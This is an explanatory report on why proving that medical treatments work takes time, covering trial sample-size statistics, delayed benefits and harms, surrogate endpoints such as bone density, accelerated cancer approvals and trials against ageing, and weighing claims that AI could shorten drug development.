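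Whether a restricted diet extends life is less clear in monkeys, even after 30 years of work. Two American groups studied rhesus macaques between 1987 and 2017. The monkeys on a restricted diet lived longer in one study but not in the other, perhaps because the second study's control monkeys were slimmer than the first's. The diet had some health benefits in both studies.

The first result for rapamycin in a primate comes from marmosets, small monkeys that age at about the same rate as dogs. Lamming cites preliminary results from a study of 66 middle-aged marmosets, in which those on rapamycin lived about 15% longer. This is encouraging, but the group was small and the full study was still unpublished in May 2026. The gain is smaller than the 23 to 26% in mice that took the highest dose from nine months of age, and about the same as in mice that started later. If TRIAD finds a similar effect,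 rapamycin will have lengthened life in mice, monkeys and dogs, which would be a good reason to expect some benefit in people. It would be much weaker evidence for the other drugs, most of which have not lengthened life even in female mice.

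## Long-term studies of patients: how soon a benefit can be seen

People age several times more slowly than dogs, and many of the diseases that kill people in old age also develop slowly. To show that a treatment prevents strokes, researchers need some untreated people to have strokes, so the time a disease takes to appear in untreated people sets a minimum time for proving that a treatment prevents it. That minimum ranges from a few weeks for some diseases to longer than the period most AI scenarios cover for others.

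### Diseases that give quick answers

Hepatitis C usually takes decades to scar the liver badly, but doctors can tell whether a patient is cured within about six months of starting treatment. Modern drugs clear the virus in 8 to 12 weeks. Doctors then wait another 12 weeks and test the blood, because any virus that survived the treatment would nearly always have multiplied enough by then to be detected.

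Some leukaemias also respond quickly. In a trial of tisagenlecleucel, a treatment made from the patient's own immune cells, 81% of 75 children and young adults with advanced leukaemia went into remission within three months. The trial began in 2015 and the FDA approved the treatment in 2017. The researchers didn't need a control group, because few of these patients were likely to recover on older drugs. But it takes longer to tell whether a remission is a cure. Within a year the treatment had failed in about half the patients, often because the leukaemia came back.

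### How many events a trial needs

Most drugs for the common diseases of later life have no such test, so researchers count heart attacks, fractures or deaths in two groups. For groups of equal size, the number of events they need is

D = 4(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ (ln HR)²

D is the number of events in both groups together, and HR is the hazard ratio the researchers expect. z₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm they accept, and is 1.96 for the usual 5% risk in a two-sided test, which looks for harm as well as benefit. z₂ depends on the trial's **power**, its chance of detecting a real effect, and is 1.28 for 90% power. (The rough formula earlier, with 31 on top, assumed 80%.) The 4 comes from splitting people equally between the groups. In the general version, in the CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations*, it is 1 ÷ p(1 − p), where p is the share of people in one of the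 groups.

The formula doesn't include the number of participants or the length of the trial. Yung, Rufibach and colleagues (2024) point out in *Balancing events, not patients, maximizes power of the logrank test* that researchers can therefore choose between a large, fast trial and a small, slow one. The table assumes that 2% of untreated people have an event each year, that everyone joins on the same day and that the drug works at once.

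| Reduction in risk | Hazard ratio | Events needed (90% power) | Time with 10,000 people | Time with 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | About 3,790 | More than 20 years | 2 years |
| 20% | 0.8 | About 844 | 4.7 years | 6 months |
| 50% | 0.5 | About 88 | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 80% | 0.2 | About 17 | 7 weeks | 5 days |

In the table, a trial of a drug that halves the risk needs about a tenth as many events as a trial of one that cuts it by a fifth. This is the best support for Amodei's argument that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He writes that the average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has side effects that researchers must measure carefully. If AI could design drugs with larger effects, many trials would be years shorter without any change in the rules.

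The advantage shrinks once a good drug exists, because doctors usually can't give the control group a placebo instead of that drug. Suppose the first drug halves the risk and a second would cut the original risk by 60%. Compared with the first drug, the second has a hazard ratio of 0.8, and only 1% of the control group has an event each year, instead of 2%. A trial of 10,000 people would take more than nine years. Rapid progress against a disease can therefore make the next improvement take longer to prove, unless that improvement is also large.

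### Osteoporosis

Teslo uses osteoporosis to show that good drugs are not enough. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in women. She reports that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. AI companies would welcome such a reliable model for other diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

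Teslo blames the cost of trials that count fractures. Even among people at high risk, few break a bone in any one year, and whether they do depends partly on their age, other illnesses and whether they fall. A Phase III trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. She also cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA usually accepts short-term markers for blood cancers, so their trials are shorter. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%.

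The lack of new osteoporosis drugs is probably due to competition from older drugs as well as to cost. Several older drugs work fairly well and are now very cheap, so a company has to develop a better one and then persuade health systems to pay much more for it.

Romosozumab, which works much like the imaginary bone drug described earlier, suggests that both Amodei and Teslo are partly right. Its large effect on spinal fractures made that benefit quick to prove, but did not settle whether the drug caused harm. In a trial of 7,180 women, 59 on placebo had a new spinal fracture within a year, compared with 16 on the drug. By the formula, about 25 events would have been enough to detect such a large effect. The year was too short to show a clear reduction in hip fractures, which are much rarer. In a second trial, 2.5% of women on romosozumab had a serious heart or circulation problem in the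 first year, compared with 1.9% on an older drug. The FDA declined to approve romosozumab in 2017, then approved it in 2019 with a warning.

### Benefits that take years to appear

According to the table, a trial of 100,000 people could show in three weeks that a drug halves the risk of a heart attack. Hardly any drug could prevent that many heart attacks so soon. If a drug takes time to work, the trial has to be extended by more than the delay, because events that occur before the drug takes effect dilute the later difference between the groups.

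Suppose a drug does nothing for a year and then halves the risk. In the trial of 10,000 people, about 200 events would occur in the first year, split evenly between the groups. The researchers would then need about 27 months using the standard analysis, compared with 7 months for a drug that worked at once. With 100,000 people they would still need about 16 months, and adding more people could never bring this below 12. If they knew the length of the delay in advance, they could plan to ignore the first year's events and finish the smaller trial in about 19 months. Yung and colleagues mention cancer immunotherapy as a treatment whose hazard ratio statisticians may expect to change during the trial.

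Statins show a benefit after a short delay. They lower cholesterol within weeks, but the fatty deposits in the arteries change more slowly. *Evaluation of Time to Benefit of Statins* (Yourman and colleagues, 2021) combined eight trials with a total of 65,383 adults who had no known heart disease. Doctors had to treat 100 people for 2.5 years to prevent one first heart attack or similar event. Statins prevented 0.3 events per 100 people after one year and 2.5 after five, according to Hospital Healthcare's summary. Only one of the eight trials found that statins reduced deaths from all causes, the kind of result that would matter most in a trial of a treatment for ageing.

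Trials that last a few years may also miss much of a drug's eventual benefit. *In the wake of the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study trial*, a review of 30 years of statin research, reports that the benefit of one statin kept growing during 20 years of follow-up. A trial could therefore show within a few years that a new heart drug works, but doctors would not learn for decades how much it helps people who take it for life.

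Cancer screening takes longer to save lives. *Time lag to benefit after screening for breast and colorectal cancer* (Lee, Boscardin and colleagues, 2013) combined large trials that had followed people for 8 to 20 years.

| Screening test | Time to prevent one death per 5,000 people screened | Time to prevent one death per 1,000 people screened |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms for breast cancer | 3.0 years | 10.7 years |
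| Stool tests for bowel cancer | 4.8 years | 10.3 years |

These averages are uncertain, and the 10.7 years, for example, could be anything from about 4 to 22. But a long delay makes sense, because screening finds tumours that would otherwise have killed people years later. In bowel cancer screening, the benefit grows faster over time. Preventing the first death per 1,000 people took 10.3 years, and preventing the second took only another 4.3.

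Amodei is especially hopeful about drugs that attack a cancer "in its infancy" and stop it from growing. Their effect on deaths would be similarly delayed and gradual, because even if a drug destroyed every tumour at its earliest stage, people whose cancers were already advanced would go on dying for some years. The delay might be shorter than in the old screening trials, because mammograms and stool tests prevent only a minority of deaths from breast and bowel cancer. New diagnoses would also fall before deaths did. But to cut cancer deaths by 95% within ten years, doctors would need cures for advanced cancer as well as ways to prevent it.

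### Vaccination against cervical cancer

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer. The first vaccine against it reached the market in 2006, after trials that counted infections and precancerous changes in the cervix. It took until 2020 for a national study in Sweden to show that the vaccine also prevents the cancer itself.

The newest Swedish study, *Extended follow-up of invasive cervical cancer risk after quadrivalent HPV vaccination* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), used national registers to follow 926,362 girls and women for up to 18 years. Those vaccinated before age 17 had a 79% lower rate of cervical cancer than unvaccinated women. For those vaccinated at 17 or older, the rate was 37% lower overall, and the reduction became clear only 10 to 12 years after the first dose. Many of them had probably already caught the virus, and the vaccine does not clear an existing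 infection.

By the formula, a trial would need only about 18 cancers to prove an effect as large as the one in the younger girls, but those cancers would take years to appear. In Sweden, cases started to rise steeply at age 23, when screening begins, and by age 34 only about 180 per 100,000 unvaccinated women had developed the disease. A trial that vaccinated half its participants at 13 would therefore need roughly 17,000 girls and 21 years of follow-up. A trial of a million girls could finish sooner, but probably not before they reached their early twenties.

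The original trials had this problem. Some of their Finnish participants had enrolled as teenagers between 2002 and 2005, and researchers later looked them up in the national cancer registry. *Human papillomavirus vaccine efficacy against invasive, HPV-positive cancers* reports that by 2019 no HPV-related cancers had occurred among about 3,300 vaccinated women, and 17 had occurred among about 16,500 unvaccinated women. If the vaccine did nothing and both groups had the same amount of follow-up, all 17 cancers would fall in the unvaccinated group by chance about 4% of the time. So even after 14 to 17 years, the trial participants alone provided only moderately strong evidence.

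Registers cover far more people, but nobody assigned those people to vaccination at random. The vaccinated Swedish women tended to have richer and better-educated parents, which Wu and colleagues adjusted for. The review *HPV-related cancer prevention in Spain* reports a similar result from England, where cervical cancer fell by 87% among women who had been offered the vaccine at 12 or 13. Differences in family background are unlikely to explain both results.

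Researchers could get answers sooner by enrolling people at higher risk. *Long-term risks of invasive cervical cancer following HPV infection* reports that 144 of 47,625 women in Manchester developed cervical cancer within 30 years. Those who carried HPV at the start had about 20 times the risk of those who did not. A trial in women with HPV would therefore accumulate cancer cases much faster, but it could not test a vaccine that has to be given before infection.

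### Alzheimer's disease

Trials to prevent Alzheimer's disease face the same choice. The protein amyloid builds up in the brain long before memory fails. *Estimating the time course of biomarker changes in Alzheimer’s disease* used repeated brain scans and memory tests from two large studies to place patients on a single timeline. The disease took an estimated 20 to 25 years to progress from the first positive amyloid scan to the last stage of dementia, with no symptoms for the first 7 to 11 years.

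In the rare inherited form of the disease, the silent phase may be longer. *15 years of longitudinal genetic, clinical, cognitive, imaging, and biochemical measures* reports the first amyloid changes up to two decades before symptoms were expected, and a decline in test scores 5 to 10 years before. Part of the difference may come from how a positive scan is defined, since a certain amount of amyloid must build up first.

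If these estimates are right, a drug that stopped amyloid from ever building up could prevent few cases of memory loss in the first seven years or so of a trial, because nearly everyone due to develop symptoms in that time would already have amyloid at the start. Neither more participants nor a better drug of the same kind would change this.

Researchers have therefore mostly tested prevention in people who already have amyloid but no symptoms. The dates in the table come from *Can we detect and treat Alzheimer’s disease a decade before dementia?* (2026) by Sperling, a neurologist who helps lead several of the trials.

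| Trial | Participants | Drug | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4 | Healthy people aged 65 to 85 with amyloid | Solanezumab | No benefit after 4.5 years (2023) |
| TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 | Healthy people aged 55 to 80 with signs of amyloid | Donanemab | Expected in 2027 |
| AHEAD 3-45 | Healthy people with medium or high amyloid | Lecanemab | Expected in 2028 |
| DIAN Primary Prevention | People from families with inherited Alzheimer's | Remternetug | Expected in 2034 |

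The failure of A4 is weak evidence about the other trials because solanezumab, unlike donanemab and lecanemab, did not clear existing amyloid plaques. But it took nine years, from 2014 to 2023, to find out that A4 had failed. TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 began in August 2021 and is event-driven, meaning it ends when enough participants have started to decline. This may take up to 332 weeks (more than six years), according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*. AI Analytics, which republishes the registry entry, lists November 2027 as the date for the main data.

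A trial could be much faster if it enrolled only people at the highest risk. Sperling reports that among healthy people with the highest levels of Alzheimer's markers, more than half developed memory problems or dementia within five years. At that rate, a trial of a drug that immediately halved the risk would need only about 1,000 participants and 11 months. However, these people also have the most damage. Sperling argues that once there is a lot of amyloid in the brain, the protein tau can spread rapidly, and drugs against amyloid then do less good. These drugs therefore probably help the people at highest risk least.

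Trials in people who already have symptoms give results sooner, partly because researchers can measure each person's decline and don't have to wait for clinical events. The newest example is a Phase II trial of diranersen, a drug that reduces tau. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) describes the interim results. People on the 60-milligram dose had declined 26% less after 76 weeks, and 38% less after 96 weeks, than those first assigned to placebo, as measured by the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes, an 18-point scale of thinking and daily life.

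The gap after 96 weeks was 1.09 points, which implies that the placebo group had worsened by about 2.9. If people decline at a steady pace, a drug that stopped the disease completely would produce the same gap in about 37 weeks. This is Amodei's argument again, and it holds much better for treatment than for prevention. But even a perfect drug would need most of a year to show this benefit, because untreated patients take that long to get measurably worse.

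### Harms that appear late

A stronger drug makes the benefit easier to prove, but it doesn't make rare or late harms easier to find. Statisticians use the **rule of three** for harms that did not occur in a trial. If *n* people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. (At a rate of 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no cases is about 5%.) If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If 100 million healthy people then took the drug to slow their ageing, up to 100,000 of them could have liver failure.

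The rule also covers only harms that appear during the trial, so following 30,000 people for a month cannot reveal harms that take ten years to develop.

The best-known example is diethylstilbestrol, an artificial oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. A trial in 1953 found that it didn't work, but many doctors kept prescribing it. In 1971 researchers in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, most of whom were in their teens or early twenties. About 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the cancer. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, researchers would have had to follow about 3,000 daughters for some 20 years.

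Mice exposed to the drug before birth later developed similar tumours, so a better choice of experiments might have given an earlier warning. An AI that predicted such dangers well could prevent some disasters of this kind, but the history of gene therapy shows why it might not prevent all.

Around 2000, doctors in Paris and London treated 20 boys who had been born without a working immune system. They used a virus to carry a healthy gene into the boys' blood-forming cells. Within about six years, five of the boys had leukaemia, because the virus had inserted itself near genes that can drive cancer. Researchers understood the cause and designed viruses they expected to be safer. Yet seven of the 67 boys treated with one of the newer viruses for a fatal brain disease developed blood cancers, between 14 months and almost eight years after treatment. The FDA approved that treatment in 2022.

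The FDA recommends up to 15 years of follow-up for treatments that permanently change a patient's DNA, including gene editing. For KJ Muldoon, who was treated as a baby in 2025, this could last until 2040. A treatment can be approved before follow-up ends. But if a healthy 50-year-old took a new gene therapy against ageing, doctors could not know after five years what its effects would be in the tenth year.

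## Trials that checked surrogate markers against real outcomes

Many of these long trials would be much shorter if researchers measured a marker instead of counting strokes or deaths. Regulators already accept many such markers as surrogate endpoints, and FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists those the agency has relied on. But a treatment can improve a marker without helping patients, or while harming them.

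A drug can improve a surrogate marker without helping patients because the marker isn't on the causal path to the disease. For example, smokers often have yellow fingers, which predict lung cancer, but scrubbing the stains off doesn't prevent it. A marker may also capture only part of a disease, so a drug can correct that part without changing the rest. Or the drug may cause other harm that the marker doesn't reflect.

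### Three markers that misled doctors

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. People with more of them are more likely to die suddenly, and an extra beat can set off a fatal rhythm, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains. In the 1980s, doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether using drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, a surrogate marker, saved lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. Only the 1,727 whose extra beats had declined went on to the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. This selection favored the drugs. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died,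 compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated.

The researchers could not explain all the deaths. Some patients died of disturbed heart rhythms, but deaths from shock after a new heart attack were also more common in the group taking the drugs. Milder heart problems were equally common in both groups, so doctors had little early warning.

Torcetrapib failed in a different way. It raises HDL, often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the results of ILLUMINATE, a trial in which 15,067 patients took either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL rose by 72% and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, fell by 25%. But the rate of heart attacks, strokes and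 similar events was 25% higher than on the statin alone, and the death rate was 58% higher. The trial was due to last about four and a half years but ended in December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days.

Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone, which probably did some of the harm. It raises blood pressure even in rats, which lack the protein it is meant to block, so this effect doesn't come from blocking that protein. But *High-Density Lipoprotein* points out that dalcetrapib, which blocks the same protein without raising blood pressure, did not reduce heart deaths either. Companies have tested four such drugs in large outcome trials, according to the review *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*. Only anacetrapib helped, by about as much as its effect on LDL would predict. HDL itself therefore seems to have little effect on heart disease.

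A more recent case is voxelotor, a drug for sickle cell disease, an inherited disease in which red blood cells become stiff and crescent-shaped. These cells break down early, causing anaemia, and block small blood vessels, causing attacks of severe pain. The FDA granted voxelotor accelerated approval in 2019 because it raised haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2025), haemoglobin rose by more than 1 gram per decilitre in 51% of patients on the approved dose and 7% of those on placebo.

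A later trial tested voxelotor in 236 children at risk of stroke. Haemoglobin improved again, and so did the speed of blood flow in the brain, which predicts strokes. But children on voxelotor had about 1.1 pain attacks a year, compared with 0.6 on placebo, and eight died, compared with two on placebo. If the drug made no difference, a split of ten deaths at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The rise in pain attacks is much harder to explain by chance.

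Pfizer withdrew voxelotor in September 2024, nearly five years after its approval (FDA, 2024). Most of the children studied lived in sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria is common. The trial behind the approval had not shown the same harm, and the EMA could not establish the cause. One expert the agency consulted suggested that less oxygen might reach the tissues, which is plausible because voxelotor makes haemoglobin hold oxygen more tightly. In August 2026 Pfizer (2026) said there was no viable path to returning the drug to the US market.

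### Markers that held up

Early trials of HIV drugs counted CD4 cells, immune cells that the virus destroys. This marker was disappointing, although some others have served patients very well. In the Concorde trial, people who started the drug zidovudine early had higher CD4 counts, but after three years they had not lived longer than those who started late.

The amount of virus in the blood was a much better marker. In a 1997 trial of 1,156 patients, adding a third drug to two older ones lowered the amount of virus much further. In less than a year, 6% of patients on three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those on two. The FDA now gives ordinary approval to HIV drugs that keep the virus undetectable for 48 weeks. The marker works because the virus causes the disease, so stopping it from multiplying removes the cause.

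Blood pressure has support from more trials than almost any other surrogate marker. In a 2016 analysis of 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants, lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) by 10 points cut strokes by about 27% and deaths by 13%. Many kinds of drug produce this benefit. But blood pressure is not a perfectly reliable marker. In a large American trial, patients on doxazosin developed heart failure about twice as often as patients on an older drug, although the two groups' blood pressures differed only slightly.

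### How researchers test a marker

In CAST, the marker did predict death, since patients with more extra beats died more often. A correlation among patients therefore cannot validate a surrogate. Looking only at people who take the drug doesn't help much either, because those whose marker improves may have been healthier from the start.

Researchers instead compare whole trials. For each trial, they calculate how much the treatment changed the marker and the outcome relative to the control group. If the marker is a good surrogate, treatments with a larger effect on the marker should also have a larger effect on the outcome. The table gives an invented example with five bone drugs.

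| Drug | Gain in bone density | Reduction in fractures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 15% |
| C | 3% | 35% |
| D | 4% | 30% |
| E | 5% | 50% |

The straight line that best fits these results predicts 9.5 percentage points fewer fractures for each extra 1% of density. The **trial-level R²** measures how well the line fits:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the line's predictions ÷ squared differences from the average result)

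Here the average reduction is 28%. The squared differences from it add up to 1,030, and the squared errors of the line's predictions add up to 127.5, so R² is 1 − 127.5/1,030, or 0.88. R² would be 1 if the gain in density predicted the effect on fractures exactly, and 0 if it didn't help predict it.

Adding a sixth drug that raises density by 4% but increases fractures by 20% lowers R² to 0.09. One drug that works differently can make a marker that looked excellent unreliable, and nobody could have seen this from the first five trials.

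Real analyses also give more weight to larger trials. Researchers often treat an R² above 0.65 as strong, but regulators don't apply a fixed cut-off. Diastolic blood pressure (the lower reading), a long-accepted surrogate for stroke, has an R² of only 0.58, according to *Proxy Praxis* (2025), a series on surrogate endpoints from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

### Twelve years to qualify bone density

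Doctors have measured bone density since the 1980s, and companies once used it as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis trials. But fluoride made bones denser without preventing fractures, because it changes the chemistry of bone and makes it brittle. Since the mid-1990s, companies have had to count fractures in these trials.

In 2013 a group of academics started a project called SABRE to re-establish bone density as a surrogate marker for fractures. They needed no new experiments because nearly every osteoporosis trial had measured both. But the data belonged to many companies, some of which had merged or sold their drugs. The Institute for Progress reports that finding the data and negotiating for them took more effort than the science, and that the team had only about $2 million for the project. The team eventually collected data from 52 trials with 160,000 patients, by UCSF's count.

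The team had analysed the data by 2018 and then spent seven years in the FDA's qualification programme. In March 2024 the FDA promised a ruling within ten months, according to ASBMR (2024), the bone research society that supported the project, but the ruling took 21 months.

Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, report that gains in hip bone density predicted fracture reduction well across trials of different designs and drug types. The R² was 0.73 for spinal fractures and 0.71 for all fractures that came to a doctor's attention. The spinal figure rests on 14 trials, and the true value could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.84. The researchers estimate that a drug must raise hip density over two years by about 1.4 percentage points more than placebo to predict a clear reduction in spinal fractures, and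 by 2.0 points more for the broader group.

Measuring density after one year instead of two lowered the R² to 0.59 and 0.46. A shorter wait made the marker less reliable.

On 19 December 2025 the FDA accepted the marker for Phase III trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis. FDA (2025) specifies the change in hip density after 24 months, but the Institute for Progress had hoped for trials shorter than 18 months. Fracture trials take two to five years, so the marker will save at most three years and sometimes nothing. The savings in participants and money are much larger. A trial using the marker might need only 500 to 1,000 participants and cost under $100 million, at most a fifth of the cost of a fracture trial.

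Smaller trials will also miss more harms. Merck tested odanacatib in more than 16,000 women, and it reduced fractures by about as much as its effect on bone density predicted, but Merck abandoned the drug because it increased the risk of stroke. If 500 women took such a drug and none had a particular side effect, that side effect could still affect 1 woman in 170, by the rule of three.

Institutional delay took up most of SABRE's twelve years. With more money, a shared store of trial data and a quicker regulator, the team might have finished in two or three years. But the fracture trials it used were published over more than 20 years, and more funding for SABRE would not have produced them sooner. The Institute for Progress thinks that validating a newly discovered marker could take several decades under the present system. It may take less time if old trials kept blood samples or scans in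 which researchers could measure the new marker.

### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

Under rules dating from 1992, a drug that meets an unmet need can receive accelerated approval based on an unvalidated marker if the marker is "reasonably likely" to predict the drug's benefit. A later trial must then confirm that benefit. According to DCRI (2026), a clinical research institute at Duke University, companies and regulators are both uncertain how a marker progresses from "reasonably likely" to "validated".

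Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs, and the usual markers are tumour shrinkage and the time before the cancer grows again. AgencyIQ reports that the FDA estimates the programme brings cancer drugs to patients a median of 3.4 years earlier.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 accelerated approvals, counting each use of a drug separately. The approvals dated from 2013 to 2017, so all had at least five years of follow-up. In 20 of the 46 (43%), a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. Yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

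The gap arises because the FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation. Of the 48 conversions from accelerated to regular approval between 2013 and 2023, only 19 relied on longer survival, while 21 relied on delayed cancer growth and seven on tumour shrinkage. One drug won regular approval although its confirmatory trial had failed. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) quotes Cliff's objection that the FDA "relinquishes significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because the agency then has more difficulty insisting on further trials.

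Newer studies give similar or lower figures. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers approvals from 1992 to 2022, and 34 of its 102 confirmatory trials showed longer survival. Only 35 of the trials reported on quality of life, which improved in 14. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) found evidence of longer survival for 27 of 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020. Trials had shown no such benefit for 30 uses, and the effect on survival was unknown for the other 33.

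Some of the unproven drugs may work. Patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides any effect on survival, and some companies tested the drug without a control group. But the approval system was supposed to establish whether these drugs work, and after five years or more without an answer, it has failed to do so. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 18 of 67 American approvals still awaiting confirmation had passed the deadline for their trials.

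Defenders of early approval reply that patients with advanced cancer cannot wait for certainty. Imatinib, which turned a deadly leukaemia into a disease that most patients live with for many years, was approved this way in 2001. Naci and colleagues estimate that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, took a cancer drug during its early-access period and together gained 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months each.

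The benefit varied widely around that average. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain, and nearly half of the patients took a drug for a use that did not lengthen life. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20 billion. The estimated benefit may be too high because it applies trial results to Medicare patients, who are often older and frailer than trial participants.

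These figures give some support to optimism about AI, because early approval would be the right decision more often if AI designed more drugs as good as imatinib. Today early approval is mostly a bet on drugs with modest effects, and the benefits of a few very good ones make up for the rest.

### Aducanumab, Makena and the reforms

In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared amyloid from the brain. Biogen had stopped both Phase III trials in 2019, when an early analysis suggested they would fail. When more data came in, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly in one trial, but the other trial showed no benefit. None of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted to accept the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Medicare restricted payment, few patients took the drug, and Biogen dropped it in 2024 without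 finishing the confirmatory trial.

Amyloid may still be a useful marker. Lecanemab, which also clears it, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in a Phase III trial, and the FDA gave it regular approval in 2023. But the drug removes most of the amyloid, so a 27% slowing suggests that amyloid levels reflect only part of the disease.

The FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 after a trial of 463 women in which 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The trial used the timing of birth as a surrogate for the baby's health. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, the drug improved neither the timing of birth nor the babies' health. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the company resisted, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

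In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must also report on progress every six months. HealthDay (2024) reports that the FDA can now withdraw a drug more quickly when the maker doesn't meet its commitments. Liu and colleagues found that the typical time to withdrawal had already fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6 among drugs approved between 2013 and 2017.

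### What AI could change

AI should be good at finding new markers because it can search scans, blood proteins and genes for patterns that people would miss. Teslo expects it to help by comparing data from many trials, but she thinks institutions will remain the main obstacle. The history of bone density as a surrogate marker supports her view.

Chance correlations are another obstacle. Suppose an AI measures 5,000 blood proteins in ten old trials and looks for those whose changes predict the treatment's effect on survival. Even if none of the proteins were related to survival, about 24 would reach an R² of 0.65 by chance. A better model could rule out some of these as biologically implausible, but testing the rest would require more trials, and for many diseases ten good trials with stored blood don't exist.

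AI might be more useful for detecting separate harms. According to *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, a risk score made from blood proteins would have revealed torcetrapib's danger after three months, well before the trial ended. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* uses blood samples from 494 participants in the same trial, half of whom later died or had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure. This is promising, but torcetrapib is only one drug, and the researchers already knew it was harmful. A fair test would be to predict the results of trials that are still running.

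Surrogate markers are hardest to trust for new kinds of drug, because the evidence for them comes from older ones. LDL cholesterol is among the best surrogates in medicine, largely because of evidence from statin trials. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter, yet more patients died taking it than in the control group. If AI produces many drugs that act in untried ways, the markers that make trials fast would be least reliable for the most original treatments, and any of these drugs could improve a marker but harm patients, as torcetrapib and fluoride did.

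Surrogate markers sometimes do predict real outcomes. Romosozumab raised hip bone density by about 6% in a year, compared with 1 to 3.5% for three earlier bone-building drugs, and its effect on fractures was still within the range that Vilaca and colleagues' analysis predicted. Researchers could confirm this because the company had counted fractures. A regulator could therefore require outcome trials for the first drug of each new type and accept the marker for later ones, which would speed up the later drugs but not the first.

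*Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* uses hip bone density as an example for research on ageing, where scientists hope that "ageing clocks" can also serve as surrogate markers. However, the use of hip density was supported by dozens of fracture trials, many of which tested drugs that worked.

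## Human trials against ageing and tests of biological age

Researchers can judge a bone drug by counting fractures, but no single event measures ageing in the same way. Ageing raises the risk of nearly everything that kills older people, so the most direct sign that a drug slows it would be a death rate that rises more slowly with age.

### What a halt to ageing would look like

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates grow by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. In rich countries today they double about every eight years for most of adult life. If *m₀* is a group's yearly death rate now, its rate *t* years later will be

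m(t) = m₀ × 2^(t/8)

which means that each extra year of age adds about 9%.

Suppose a drug completely stops ageing in people whose yearly risk of death is 1.5%, roughly the risk of Americans aged 66. Their risk stays at 1.5% while the control group's rises by 9% a year. The hazard ratio is 1 ÷ 1.09, or 0.92, after one year and 0.65 after five. Over the five years, about 9.0% of the control group and 7.2% of the treated group die, so even a complete halt to ageing prevents only about a fifth of the deaths in that time.

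The table estimates how many people a trial would need for 90% power, using the event formula from the long-term studies. The estimates assume that everyone starts on the same day and takes the drug throughout.

| Effect of the drug | 1-year trial | 5-year trial | 10-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing stops | 1.5 million people | 10,000 | 1,100 |
| Ageing slows by half | 5.7 million | 38,000 | 3,800 |
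| Ageing slows by a fifth | 35 million | 230,000 | 22,000 |

A five-year trial of 10,000 people is large but feasible, so a drug that stopped ageing could be recognised within the period of most AI scenarios. Recognising a drug with a modest effect in that time would require an enormous trial. Trials in older volunteers could be smaller. At about age 82, when the yearly risk of death is near 6%, a five-year trial of a drug that stopped ageing completely would need only about 3,000 people, although a drug that has to act early might not work in people that old.

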